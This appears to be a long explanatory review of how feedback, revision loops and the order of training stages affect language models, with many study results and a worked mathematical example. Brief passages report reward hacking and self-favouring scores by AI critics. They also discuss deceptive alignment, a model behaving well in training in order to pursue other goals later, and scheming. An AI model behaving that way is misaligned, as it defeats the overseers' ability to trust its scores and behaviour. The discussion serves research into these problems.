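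| Test and model | First answer | Ordinary feedback | Edited answer, old conversation kept | Edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain came from the edit itself on the science questions, and from continuing without the old conversation on the maths problems. These results may overstate the benefit of the edit, because GPT-5-mini wrote the corrected sentences and is far stronger than the models it was helping. However, GPT-5-mini edited appropriately in only 41% of the cases checked for Gemma on MATH-hard, so a careful person might do better.

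Choi and colleagues also asked 15 people who had written academic papers to revise AI summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated editing in place above ordinary feedback on all five questions, and the difference was largest for how tired they felt. They liked combining the two best, often using messages to restructure the text and direct edits to polish it. Most commercial providers don't let users continue from edited text, which limits the method for now.

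### A critic that shares the writer's bias

In many loops, one model writes the draft, criticises it and decides whether the revision is better. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied six models that did this for up to ten rounds. They defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score. A graduate student also rated the translations from Yoruba into English on a 25-point scale. On these translations, GPT-4's self-bias grew from about 8 points to 15, but their quality didn't measurably improve.

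In translating one sentence, GPT-4 turned four-month-old mice into "four rats". Two revisions kept this error and changed little except the wording. GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to 0, a perfect mark, while the human score was −11 both times.

Some of this growth comes from the procedure, which accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous draft. This rule tends to keep drafts that the critic happens to overrate, so even a critic that made purely random errors would end up overrating the text. Larger models and accurate external feedback reduced the bias.

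*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores with those of human readers. GPT-3.5 both judged and rewrote college application essays for five rounds. Its scores rose and stayed high, while human scores for most criteria levelled off or fell. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a score improves but the quality it should measure does not. Each human reader scored at most one essay from any chain of revisions, to reduce the influence of one draft on the score of another.

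GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the human ones when it judged each essay without the conversation, so its general preferences among essays don't explain the inflated scores. Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. Scores were inflated when both saw one round, and more so when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge and the human readers was no longer statistically significant. Shared context seems to matter more than the amount of context, but each setting had only 23 essays, so the study could have missed a smaller gap. The inflation was milder with GPT-4.

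These results, and the finding that an earlier score in the prompt can sway an AI judge, support giving the critic a fresh context. A fresh context won't help the critic catch a mistake that both it and the writer have learned.

A more recent test found little favouritism. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents wrote 117 research papers and each agent reviewed all of them. Codex gave everyone its lowest scores and Kimi Code gave everyone its highest, but neither clearly favoured its own work. The 2024 results might therefore reflect generosity to everybody rather than self-favouritism, since Xu and colleagues had each model score only its own output.

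The critic's size seems to have little effect on the final answers. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) compared critics from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The largest found more errors than the smallest, but its critiques led to only slightly better final answers. Revisions based on even the smallest critic's feedback were better than revisions made without a critique, so the benefit didn't come only from giving the model another try.

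### Revising or starting again

A developer can revise a draft or discard it and ask for a new one. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 16 models. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of K independent attempts. Seq@K also allows K attempts, but after each failure the model sees its earlier answers and receives feedback.

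On CLBench DKR, a test of specialist reasoning, independent attempts solved at most about 14% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% in five attempts with feedback from a critic that could see the grading criteria, and this access proved decisive. The researchers counted how many requirements a later answer met that the model's first answer had failed.

| What the model saw before trying again | Failed requirements later met |
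|---|---|
| Only the original task | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique written without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique written with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

On these tasks, seeing the old draft did not help without new information about what was wrong with it. On code, however, at least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 17 to 26 points higher when told only that its code had failed than it did with independent attempts, presumably because it could find the fault itself.

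Other models stayed close to their first answer. In coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash repeated its previous attempt exactly in 48% of its revisions. In another test, GPT-5.2 played a side-job adviser that was supposed to decline unrelated questions, but it answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. It was told that it should have declined, yet in all four revisions it kept arguing the point and changed only the side job it recommended.

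An AI annotator judged that 44% of 842 revisions addressed all the feedback, but many of these still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous answer had met. A revision can also turn a safe answer harmful.

A model's gain from feedback had almost no correlation (−0.08) with its gain from independent retries, so a developer can't choose a model for a revision loop from its Pass@K score alone. These scores also don't show whether the order of the feedback matters. Researchers can't test that by shuffling the critiques, because each one responds to a draft that might not exist in another order. The Tsukuba experiment avoided this problem by fixing the order of the principles before the first draft.

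Yen and colleagues also tested a compromise between continuing and starting again, replacing the earlier attempts with a summary. The summary made little difference to coding and instruction following, but lowered success by 6 to 7 points on specialist reasoning and research reports and by 14 points on medical questions.

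## Theory of why training order changes a model

A training step adjusts the model's current parameters, just as a revision edits the current draft. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output.

The *loss* measures how badly a model does on a dataset. It is like the height of a landscape where each location is one setting of the model's parameters. The *gradient* gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the model's location, and how steeply it rises. A training step moves the model in the opposite direction, by the size of the gradient multiplied by a small number called the *learning rate*. The *curvature* is how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves. For a model with many parameters, a table of numbers called the *Hessian* describes the curvature.

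Suppose dataset A contains safe answers and dataset B contains short ones. A training step on A changes the model's weights, which slightly changes the gradient on B, so the next step, on B, differs from the one the model would have taken from its original weights. If B had come first, it would have changed the step on A instead.

### The gap after one step on each dataset

Let θ₀ be the starting parameters and η the learning rate. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for the two datasets and H_A and H_B the curvatures, all measured at the start. A step on A takes the model to θ₀ − ηg_A. Since the model has moved by −ηg_A, B's gradient has changed from g_B to roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A. A step on B then leads to

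θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

The reverse order gives the same first three terms but ends with η²H_A g_B. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + smaller terms

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the smaller terms shrink with the cube of the learning rate if the curvature changes smoothly. The quantity in parentheses is called the *Lie bracket*. When it is zero, the two steps commute, apart from those smaller terms.

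A model with a single parameter shows how training order can matter. The parameter θ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Loss A has its minimum at 1 and a curvature of 1, so its slope is θ − 1. Loss B has its minimum at −1 and a curvature of 4, so its slope is 4(θ + 1).

| Order | After the first step | Slope of the other loss there | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.1 | 4.4 | −0.34 |
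| B then A | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.26 |

The gap is −0.34 − (−0.26), or −0.08. At the starting point the slopes are −1 and 4, so the formula gives 0.1² × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4), which is also −0.08. The match is exact because each loss has constant curvature.

Each order ends closer to the minimum of the dataset that came last, which is a recency effect. For two losses of this kind, the gap between the endpoints equals η² times both curvatures times the distance from A's minimum to B's, so it vanishes if the minima coincide. If both minima were at 1, the model would end at 0.46 in either order.

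With more parameters, training order can still matter even when the losses share a minimum. Suppose each of two losses has a long, straight valley, the valleys cross, and each training step takes the model to the nearest point on one valley's floor. These steps are projections, like the answers in Wang and Busemeyer's model of survey questions. They commute, meaning that their order doesn't change the result, only if the valleys cross at a right angle or run along the same line.

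Halving the learning rate cuts the one-step gap to a quarter, but longer training enlarges the gap. Reversing the order of 20 steps on A and 20 on B swaps 400 pairs of steps, so the gap would be about 400 times as large if the model stayed close to its starting point. In the example, the parameter ends at −1.00 if B came last and 0.76 if A did. That gap is only 22 times the one-step gap, because the later dataset has moved the model most of the way to its own minimum. The formula therefore describes only the start of an order effect, not its eventual size.

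### Optimizers that use past gradients

The derivation assumes that each step depends only on the current gradient. Developers commonly train language models with AdamW, an update rule that also uses running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that these averages make order matter more.

With momentum at the common setting of 0.9, a gradient has 10% of its effect immediately and the rest in shrinking portions over later steps. After 16 steps, the first gradient has had about 82% of its effect and the last only 10%. Swapping those two gradients therefore changes the result even if the loss surface has no curvature. The difference is then proportional to the learning rate instead of its square, so it shrinks more slowly as the learning rate falls. If training continues, the late gradients have the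 rest of their effect, and repeated reshuffling can average out the differences.

Sweeney measured how much this kind of variation matters when a developer compares two sets of training data. He trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on two mixes of maths and code, one 50/50 and one 70/30, with 25 random orders of each. At the highest of three learning rates, the average difference between the mixes was less than a third of the standard deviation between orders. Comparing one run of each mix gave a difference in the wrong direction 44% of the time. By his formula, a developer would need about 170 runs of each mix for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

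### Predicting the better order

Developers usually care more about the loss on some target dataset than about the parameters. To predict how order affects that loss, Sweeney takes the dot product of the Lie bracket and the gradient of the target loss. A negative result predicts that training on A then B will give the lower target loss, and a positive result predicts the reverse.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the target loss has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 1. The Lie bracket is −8. Both orders end near −0.3, where the target's slope is also −0.3, so the product of the bracket and the slope is 2.4 and the predicted better order is B then A. This is correct, because B then A ends at −0.26, which is closer to 0 than the −0.34 reached by A then B. The target's slope is zero at the starting point and would give no prediction there, so Sweeney measures it at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B),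 which is close to where both orders end.

The calculation uses only the starting model, so a developer can make the prediction without training in either order. Sweeney tested it on DPO, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and preference pairs from different parts of UltraFeedback, a public dataset. With one step per dataset, the prediction was right about which order was better in 352 of 356 cases (98.9%). With 20 steps per dataset, the same initial prediction was right in 257 cases (72.2%), while guessing would be right in about half. The results for training on example answers were almost the same, at 98.1% and 73.1%.

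The method can also order more than two datasets. With three, it found the best of the six possible orders in 175 of 200 trials, and its pairwise predictions formed a cycle (A before B, B before C, C before A) in only 1.5% of cases.

These tests were very different from a full training run. Sweeney trained only parts of the model's last layer, about 1–2% of its parameters. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy fell from 93.0% with one step per dataset to 81.5% with 20 and 65.3% with 50, while real training often takes thousands of steps. With AdamW, accuracy after 20 steps was only 57.1%, which is consistent with the running averages adding an order effect that the formula omits. The DPO test also used a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new ones.

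The predictor is good evidence that the formula correctly describes small steps, but it doesn't show that order has large effects. Across 1,020 of Sweeney's cases, the target loss differed between the two orders by only 0.0066 on average, and a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers.

### Traces of order in the weights

If order changes the parameters, someone who inspects a trained model might be able to work out the order. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) tested this on four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Sweeney trained each model for one step on each of two kinds of text, such as code and news, in both orders. He then compared the difference between the two resulting models with the Lie bracket and correctly identified which order produced each model in 66 of 72 pairs (91.7%).

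This is largely another test of the formula, which already predicts the direction of the difference. The method also requires both models. With only one, it was right 77.8% of the time for Qwen-3-4B and no better than chance for the other three. Outsiders normally see only one model from each developer, so they couldn't use this method to reconstruct its training order.

A few words account for a surprisingly large share of the effect. Sweeney estimated how much each token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to the difference in loss between the two orders. For code and news, the largest contributors included names such as "Facebook" and "Amazon". For code and legal text, nine of the top 20 were digits. Giving the ten largest contributors 90% less weight when training Qwen-3-4B shrank the difference between the orders by a median of 32%. Doing the same to equally common tokens with low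 estimated contributions had almost no effect. A test that averages over many topics could easily miss an order effect concentrated in so few tokens.

The trace faded quickly. Sweeney gave both models in each of 20 pairs the same further training on a third kind of text. Among the 18 pairs that started with the expected trace, the median share of the trace remaining was 27% after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. But this measures only the part of the difference that lies along the original direction, so two models could lose that part and still be just as far apart in other directions.

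### Traces of order in the activations

A trace can last longer in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets in turn. Each dataset contained questions and answers about a different group of famous people, with their names replaced by random strings so the model couldn't recognise them.

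The researchers then asked the model about these people in a new way and averaged the activations for each group. In a suitable two-dimensional view, the six averages lay on a straight line in the order of training. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people left out of the probe's training data. When the researchers mixed the six datasets from the start, probes did no better than chance.

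Retraining the model on an earlier group moved that group to the "most recent" end of the line, so a group's position doesn't depend only on when the model first saw it. The researchers then trained the model on all six groups mixed together for 30 more passes. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few passes, and then stayed roughly level. They suggest that training creates no pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

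With further training, the model could also identify which stage a name came from with about 80% accuracy. The model therefore had information about order, but the experiment doesn't show that this information normally affects its answers. A model could retain information about the order of two feedback stages and still behave as it would have after the reverse order.

### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

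The formula applies to a few small steps, and later training can either erase the gap or enlarge it. In the one-parameter example, the two models are now at −0.34 and −0.26. If both are then trained on A and B together, each step halves their distance to the combined loss's single minimum at −0.6. After ten steps, the gap between them is less than 0.0001, so order has had almost no lasting effect.

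Now suppose the loss in later training has two minima, at −1.3 and 0.7, with a ridge between them at −0.3. The model at −0.34 moves to −1.3, and the model at −0.26 moves to 0.7. The gap between the models grows from 0.08 to 2, and more training on the same data won't close it.

The gap after the first two steps is the same in both cases, so the size of an early gap doesn't establish whether training is path dependent. A later stage may remove a measurable gap, and two models separated by a tiny gap may be on opposite sides of a ridge.

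Real networks have many minima. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge towards different minima, but that this effect weakened rapidly as training went on. Feedback usually comes late, after the model has learned from vast amounts of text. If the same pattern holds at that scale, the order of feedback should matter less than the order of the earliest training data.

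Small gaps can also add up. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that reshuffling the data makes the order terms from successive steps point in random directions, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. In a fixed, repeated order, the terms can point the same way, and their sum then grows in proportion to the number of steps. If every term is the same size, the sum after 10,000 steps is about 100 times one term with reshuffling and 10,000 times one term when they all align.

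LeDoux trained a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, using 0.3% of the possible problems. When LeDoux reshuffled the examples before each pass, the network solved 0.30% of unseen problems after 5,000 passes. With either of two fixed orders, it reached 99.5% in fewer than 700 passes. One of these was a random order reused on every pass, so the success didn't require a carefully designed sequence. A third fixed order prevented learning. But the effect built up over hundreds of passes through the same examples, and feedback training normally makes only a few.

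### High and low path dependence

AI safety researchers also ask whether the result of long training depends on its path, because two models can behave identically during training and differently afterwards. Evan Hubinger is particularly concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), he asks which model training would produce when several would perform equally well.

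Hubinger describes training as having high path dependence if similar runs can produce very different models, depending on what each happens to learn along the way, and low path dependence if they converge on essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early on. Path dependence is broader than dependence on the order of training steps because it also includes differences caused by chance.

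Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes copies of BERT that had the same further training but performed very differently on new kinds of examples, and reinforcement learning runs that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail with identical settings. His evidence for low path dependence includes *grokking*, in which a network does badly on unseen arithmetic problems for a long time and then settles on an exact method. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but accepted that many cases could lie in between.

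Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, explain that if path dependence is high, a safety check halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model, and early feedback can have a lasting effect. But two companies with slightly different procedures may end up with different models. If path dependence is low, late training can replace what the model learned earlier, including any safety properties. They list eight properties that the term covers, such as variation between runs and the survival of early structures, and suspect "without proof" that these tend to occur together.

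The most systematic evidence for low path dependence comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment and recorded how each one labelled a set of test items, to estimate the probability that training would produce each pattern of labels. They then estimated the probability of each pattern among networks with randomly drawn parameters that fitted the training data perfectly. The two probabilities were closely related across several network types and update rules.

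Training therefore behaved roughly like a random draw from all the networks that fit the data. If it worked exactly this way, the order of the data would not affect the chance of each outcome, just as it does not affect a judge who follows Bayes' rule. But Mingard and colleagues found smaller differences that depended on settings such as the update rule and batch size. Their tasks were simple choices between two labels, and each network learned from one dataset until it made no training errors. A model trained in several stages of feedback, however, may no longer fit the data from earlier stages.

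### What the path could change

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, objects to treating Hebbar and Hubinger's properties as one thing. He separates three questions: whether a different random start would change the result, whether a slightly different procedure would, and whether it matters that training has to build the final model gradually instead of reaching it directly. The BERT results bear mainly on the first question. They are compatible with the results of Mingard and colleagues, because repeated random draws also produce different networks.

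Carlsmith is most interested in gradual building and compares it with evolution, which may be unable to reach some designs, such as wheels, because every intermediate form has to work. He argues that grokking doesn't settle whether the path matters, since the method a network eventually finds may still depend on what it could build first. If the order of tasks affects a model's final performance, as it plausibly does when general training comes before specialised training, that is evidence that the path matters. He regards the results of Mingard and colleagues as weak evidence against path dependence.

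Another argument for low path dependence is that with so many parameters, training can nearly always find a route to the solution it favours. Carlsmith replies that evolution presumably has a huge number of dimensions too. He guesses that the path matters but leaves the question open. His point about task order is the most relevant to feedback, because developers choose the order of the stages. The other evidence mostly concerns variation between runs on the same data.

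*Hysteresis* is a lasting effect of an earlier setting after a developer has changed it. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports it in DPO, where a setting called β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. Models trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12 on a measure of logic, compared with +0.29 for models trained only for the 200 steps at 0.01. However, the first group had twice as much training, so the extra steps could have lowered the score regardless of β. Each group also had only five runs.

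*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers have no standard way to separate the effects of data order, the optimizer's running averages and the path of the parameters. They often don't report whether they reset those averages between stages.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, did reset them when directly testing whether long training erases the effects of earlier training order. He trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical parameters, but one learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned 5–9 first. Both then had the same further training on all ten digits.

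In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 points of each other. At that point they still disagreed on about 3% of test images, and their activations differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for longer, the difference in activations rose from 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates to 0.190 after 50,000. Yet new classifiers trained on either network's activations did almost equally well if they had enough examples, so the networks seemed to hold much the same information in different forms.

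Order was the only planned difference within each pair, so it did make the networks diverge. But Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that a tiny random change at the start might have made them diverge just as much. Mutlu's main comparisons don't include pairs that share the same order but differ by a small random change. Such pairs would show whether reversing the digits has a larger lasting effect than a random change does.

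## Training runs that try both orders

Mutlu compared two training orders in small networks that recognised digits. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, did the same with a language model and DPO. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They froze its parameters and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters equal to about 1% of the model. The adapter learned one objective and then another, in both orders, for four combinations:

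- Harmlessness and helpfulness, from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons.
- Verbosity and coherence, from HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates answers on several qualities.
- Harmlessness and helpfulness again, from PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer and so give a much stronger safety signal.
- Instruction following and honesty, from UltraFeedback, which reward many of the same answers.

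Each stage was one pass through at most 9,000 preference pairs. In the second stage, DPO's frozen reference copy was the model from the first. But in testing, the researchers compared every model with the original Llama, so all the scores are on one scale.

They used two scores. The *reward margin* measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer in a pair:

reward margin = β × (trained model's log-odds − original model's log-odds)

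The log-odds here are for writing the preferred answer rather than the rejected one, and β was 0.3. If the original model was equally likely to write either answer and the trained model is ten times as likely to write the preferred answer as the rejected one, the margin is 0.3 × ln 10, or about 0.69.

*Relative accuracy* is the share of test pairs with a positive margin. The original model scores 50% by definition. A score of 60% means training moved the model in the right direction on 60% of pairs. The model may favour the right answer on more or fewer pairs than that.

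The table shows relative accuracy, with the average reward margin in brackets.

| Objective | After training on it alone | Trained first, then the other | Trained second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 67.0% (0.93) | 61.4% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.61) |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 66.1% (0.73) | 55.4% (0.23) | 57.8% (0.28) |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 86.1% (4.05) | 80.1% (3.78) | 83.9% (3.78) |
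| HelpSteer2: coherence | 66.0% (0.93) | 57.0% (0.72) | 59.8% (1.02) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | 95.6% (14.07) | 95.9% (16.93) | 95.4% (13.18) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | 67.3% (0.62) | 57.4% (1.23) | 58.7% (1.58) |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 85.1% (8.20) | 87.8% (15.11) | 87.9% (15.75) |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 82.4% (5.33) | 84.1% (13.11) | 86.0% (13.57) |

On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness and then helpfulness ended at 61.4% for harmlessness and 57.8% for helpfulness. The reverse order was slightly worse on both, at 59.7% and 55.4%.

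The order effect was small, with the final models only about two points apart. Forgetting looks far more uneven. The helpfulness margin fell by 69% when harmlessness training followed, while the harmlessness margin fell by 24% when helpfulness training followed, but these percentages compare two different objectives. Adding a second objective reduced performance much more than putting the two in the worse order. In either order, helpfulness ended 8 to 11 points below what it reached when trained alone.

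The other combinations gave different results. Verbosity and coherence each scored a few points higher when it was trained last. With the strong safety data, later helpfulness training did not weaken harmlessness. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, helpfulness accuracy fell by 10 points. The average margin still doubled, presumably because large gains on some pairs outweighed small losses on many others.

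Training on either instruction following or honesty improved the other. Training on instruction following alone raised honesty to 84.3%, more than honesty training did. This resembles the case in which two losses share a minimum, so the order of training makes little difference.

### Are the gaps larger than noise?

Bhandari and colleagues ran each order once, with one random seed, so nobody knows how much two runs in the same order would have differed. With 1,000 test pairs, the difference between two accuracies near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or somewhat less because both models were tested on the same pairs. The HH-RLHF gaps of 1.7 and 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. The largest gap, 3.8 points for verbosity, is about 1.6 standard errors.

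Six of the eight objectives scored higher when they came second, which may indicate a recency effect. If order made no difference, six or more would still score higher in second place about 14% of the time by chance.

The evidence for forgetting is stronger. HH-RLHF helpfulness fell 10.7 points after harmlessness training, which is about five standard errors. The losses were largest among the pairs on which the model had been most confident. Some of this is to be expected, since pairs chosen for high scores tend to include some that scored high by chance and later drop back.

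### Gradients at right angles

Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage and found them nearly perpendicular, with average angles between 88.4 and 90.4 degrees in all eight runs. If forgetting happened because the second objective pushed the parameters in the opposite direction to the first, which is a natural explanation, the angles would be close to 180 degrees.

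When two gradients are at right angles, a very small step for one objective leaves the other's loss unchanged. The result is therefore evidence against the simplest kind of conflict, in which every step towards helpfulness is a step away from harmlessness. The order of the stages can still matter, because the order gap also depends on curvature and small changes add up over hundreds of steps.

The measurement may also not be sensitive enough to detect conflict. The angles were just as close to 90 degrees for instruction following and honesty, even though the instruction-following margin rose from 8.2 to 15.1 during honesty training. A test that missed this improvement could also miss a similarly large decline, possibly because gradients from small batches of examples vary a lot at random, which pushes any measured angle towards 90 degrees. The researchers measured only the adapter's parameters,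 and they describe the evidence as suggestive.

### A larger effect and an attempt to remove it

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, found larger differences between orders. They trained a version of Llama 3 on harmlessness and helpfulness, then scored its answers on two measures. The harmless rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier passed. An AI judge determines the helpful win rate, on which the starting model scores 50%.

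| Method | Order | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Harmless, then helpful | 56.5% | 72.3% | 64.4% |
| DPO | Helpful, then harmless | 75.1% | 62.4% | 68.7% |
| OrthAlign | Harmless, then helpful | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| OrthAlign | Helpful, then harmless | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3% |

With plain DPO, harmlessness scored 18.5 points higher when it was trained last, and helpfulness scored 9.9 points higher. This experiment made three passes through the data at twice the learning rate Bhandari and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, since it gives the second stage more opportunity to overwrite the first. The two experiments also used different scoring methods.

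Another table in the same paper lists plain DPO's harmless rate as 66.5% instead of 56.5% for what appears to be the same run, with an identical helpful win rate. If 66.5% is correct, the gap in harmlessness between the two orders shrinks to 8.5 points, and training on harmlessness first gives the better average.

The OrthAlign method tries to prevent the second stage from undoing the first. It uses a standard technique called singular value decomposition to split the first stage's change to a layer's weights into directions ranked by strength. It then protects the strongest directions and confines the second stage to other directions. For example, if safety training had moved the weights almost entirely east and west, helpfulness training could move them only north and south.

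By default, the method releases as many directions as it can while keeping at least an estimated two-thirds of the first stage's reward. In one test, releasing 26 directions instead of 12 lowered the harmless rate from 93.8% to 81.3%.

Lin and colleagues' method improved the overall results and reduced the order effect on harmlessness, but it left the order effect on helpfulness nearly intact. Helpfulness was 9.3 points lower when it was trained first, almost the same gap as with plain DPO. Harmlessness was 4.6 points higher in that order, which offset about half of the helpfulness loss when the two scores were averaged. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to training order because the averages for the two orders, 79.6% and 77.3%, are close, but the separate scores don't support this.

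Only the second stage is constrained, so swapping the objectives changes which one can adjust the weights in any direction. This makes the result less surprising. The supporting proof also defines the protected directions by the curvature of a safety score, but the method takes them from the first stage's weight changes, and the two sets of directions are not guaranteed to match.

### Equal scores, different responses to more training

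Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, varied the training method as well as the order. Their student was a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and their teacher was the larger Qwen3-14B. They used three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates correct solutions written by the teacher.
- In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the student writes its own solutions and earns a reward when the final answer is right.
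- In distillation, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token.

The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests and one science test. The ranges cover students that entered the second stage after different amounts of first-stage training.

| First stage | Second stage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Distillation | 29.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Distillation | 35.3% |
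| Reinforcement learning | Distillation | 28.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 33.4–36.8% |
| Distillation | Reinforcement learning | 38.5–43.1% |

The students in the last two rows started with similar accuracy, with the fine-tuned ones slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps of the same reinforcement learning, every distilled student was more accurate than every fine-tuned one. The researchers considered whether more varied outputs explained the distilled students' advantage, but the two groups overlapped on that measure. A developer who checked only accuracy after the first stage would have seen no reason to prefer distillation.

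The third and fifth rows come close to a test of both orders. Reinforcement learning followed by distillation scored at least 10 points lower than distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't an exact reversal, because the first stage always used one set of maths problems and the second stage another, and the stages differed in length.

The student trained with reinforcement learning scored 38.5% before distillation and about 10 points lower afterward, although its teacher scored 42.1%. Distillation rewards a student for resembling its teacher rather than for being right, and the student became more like its teacher as its accuracy fell. Its final score was about the same as that of a student with no first stage, so distillation seems to have erased the earlier gain. But the benefit of supervised fine-tuning survived distillation, so the last stage doesn't always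 erase gains from the first.

The length of distillation also mattered. Accuracy during distillation peaked after 50 steps, and the student that switched to reinforcement learning at that point reached 43.1%. Students that distilled for longer before switching reached 38.5–40.8%.

The ranges don't measure variation between random seeds, and Acikgoz and colleagues don't claim statistical significance at that level. The ranking was the same with two smaller student models, but there the distilled version was already ahead before reinforcement learning began.

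In a smaller experiment, a student model learned in four rounds from successive versions of one teacher. The student ended at 21.4% on four of the tests when the versions went from least to most trained, and at 16.6% when every round used the final version. In the reverse order, the student did not keep improving from round to round. Each schedule had only one run, and many solutions hit the length limit, so this is weak evidence for starting with the least trained version.

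### Four stages in a row

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a longer sequence of four skills: maths, answering questions with a search tool, customer service for an online shop, and following precise instructions. The table shows its score on one test for each skill.

| After training on | Maths | Search | Customer service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
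| Nothing yet | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Maths | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Customer-service training wiped out nearly all the gains in maths and search. The instruction stage then brought search back to 33.5 without any search training, so the model must have kept much of what it had learned about searching, even though it was failing to use it. A low score after one stage therefore doesn't prove that the earlier training is permanently lost.

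The stages' reinforcement learning updates were again almost exactly at right angles. That offers little protection if a model can still forget so much. However, the customer-service stage also included supervised fine-tuning, which generally changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did.

Wang and colleagues kept the order fixed to imitate a realistic pipeline. The two earliest skills, maths and search, suffered most, but the experiment can't show whether this was because they came first or because they are easier to disrupt than the other two.

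### The case for training on everything together

If each DPO stage reached its exact solution, neither the order of the stages nor the choice between separate and joint training would matter. Each stage would multiply the odds between two answers by a factor that depends on the raters' preferences. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a long, safe answer to the drain question and a short, careless one. Safety training multiplies the odds of the long answer by 4, and brevity training halves them. The odds end up at 2 to 1 in either order, as they did with evidence under Bayes' rule. Training once on the sum of the two rewards, at the same β, also gives 2 to 1.

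This requires each stage to reach its exact optimum for every prompt, but real datasets cover few prompts. In HH-RLHF, fewer than 1% of prompts appear in both the helpful and the harmless set. A brevity dataset with no questions about chemicals doesn't specify how answers about bleach should change, but training on it can still change them because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

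Joint training keeps both datasets present throughout:

joint loss = γ × helpfulness loss + (1 − γ) × harmlessness loss

Here γ sets the weight of each objective. If a step damages harmlessness, the joint loss reflects the damage and later steps can repair it. In the one-parameter example, the two losses add up to 1.6 at their joint minimum. After 20 steps on each dataset in turn, they add up to about 2.0 if B came last and 6.2 if A came last.

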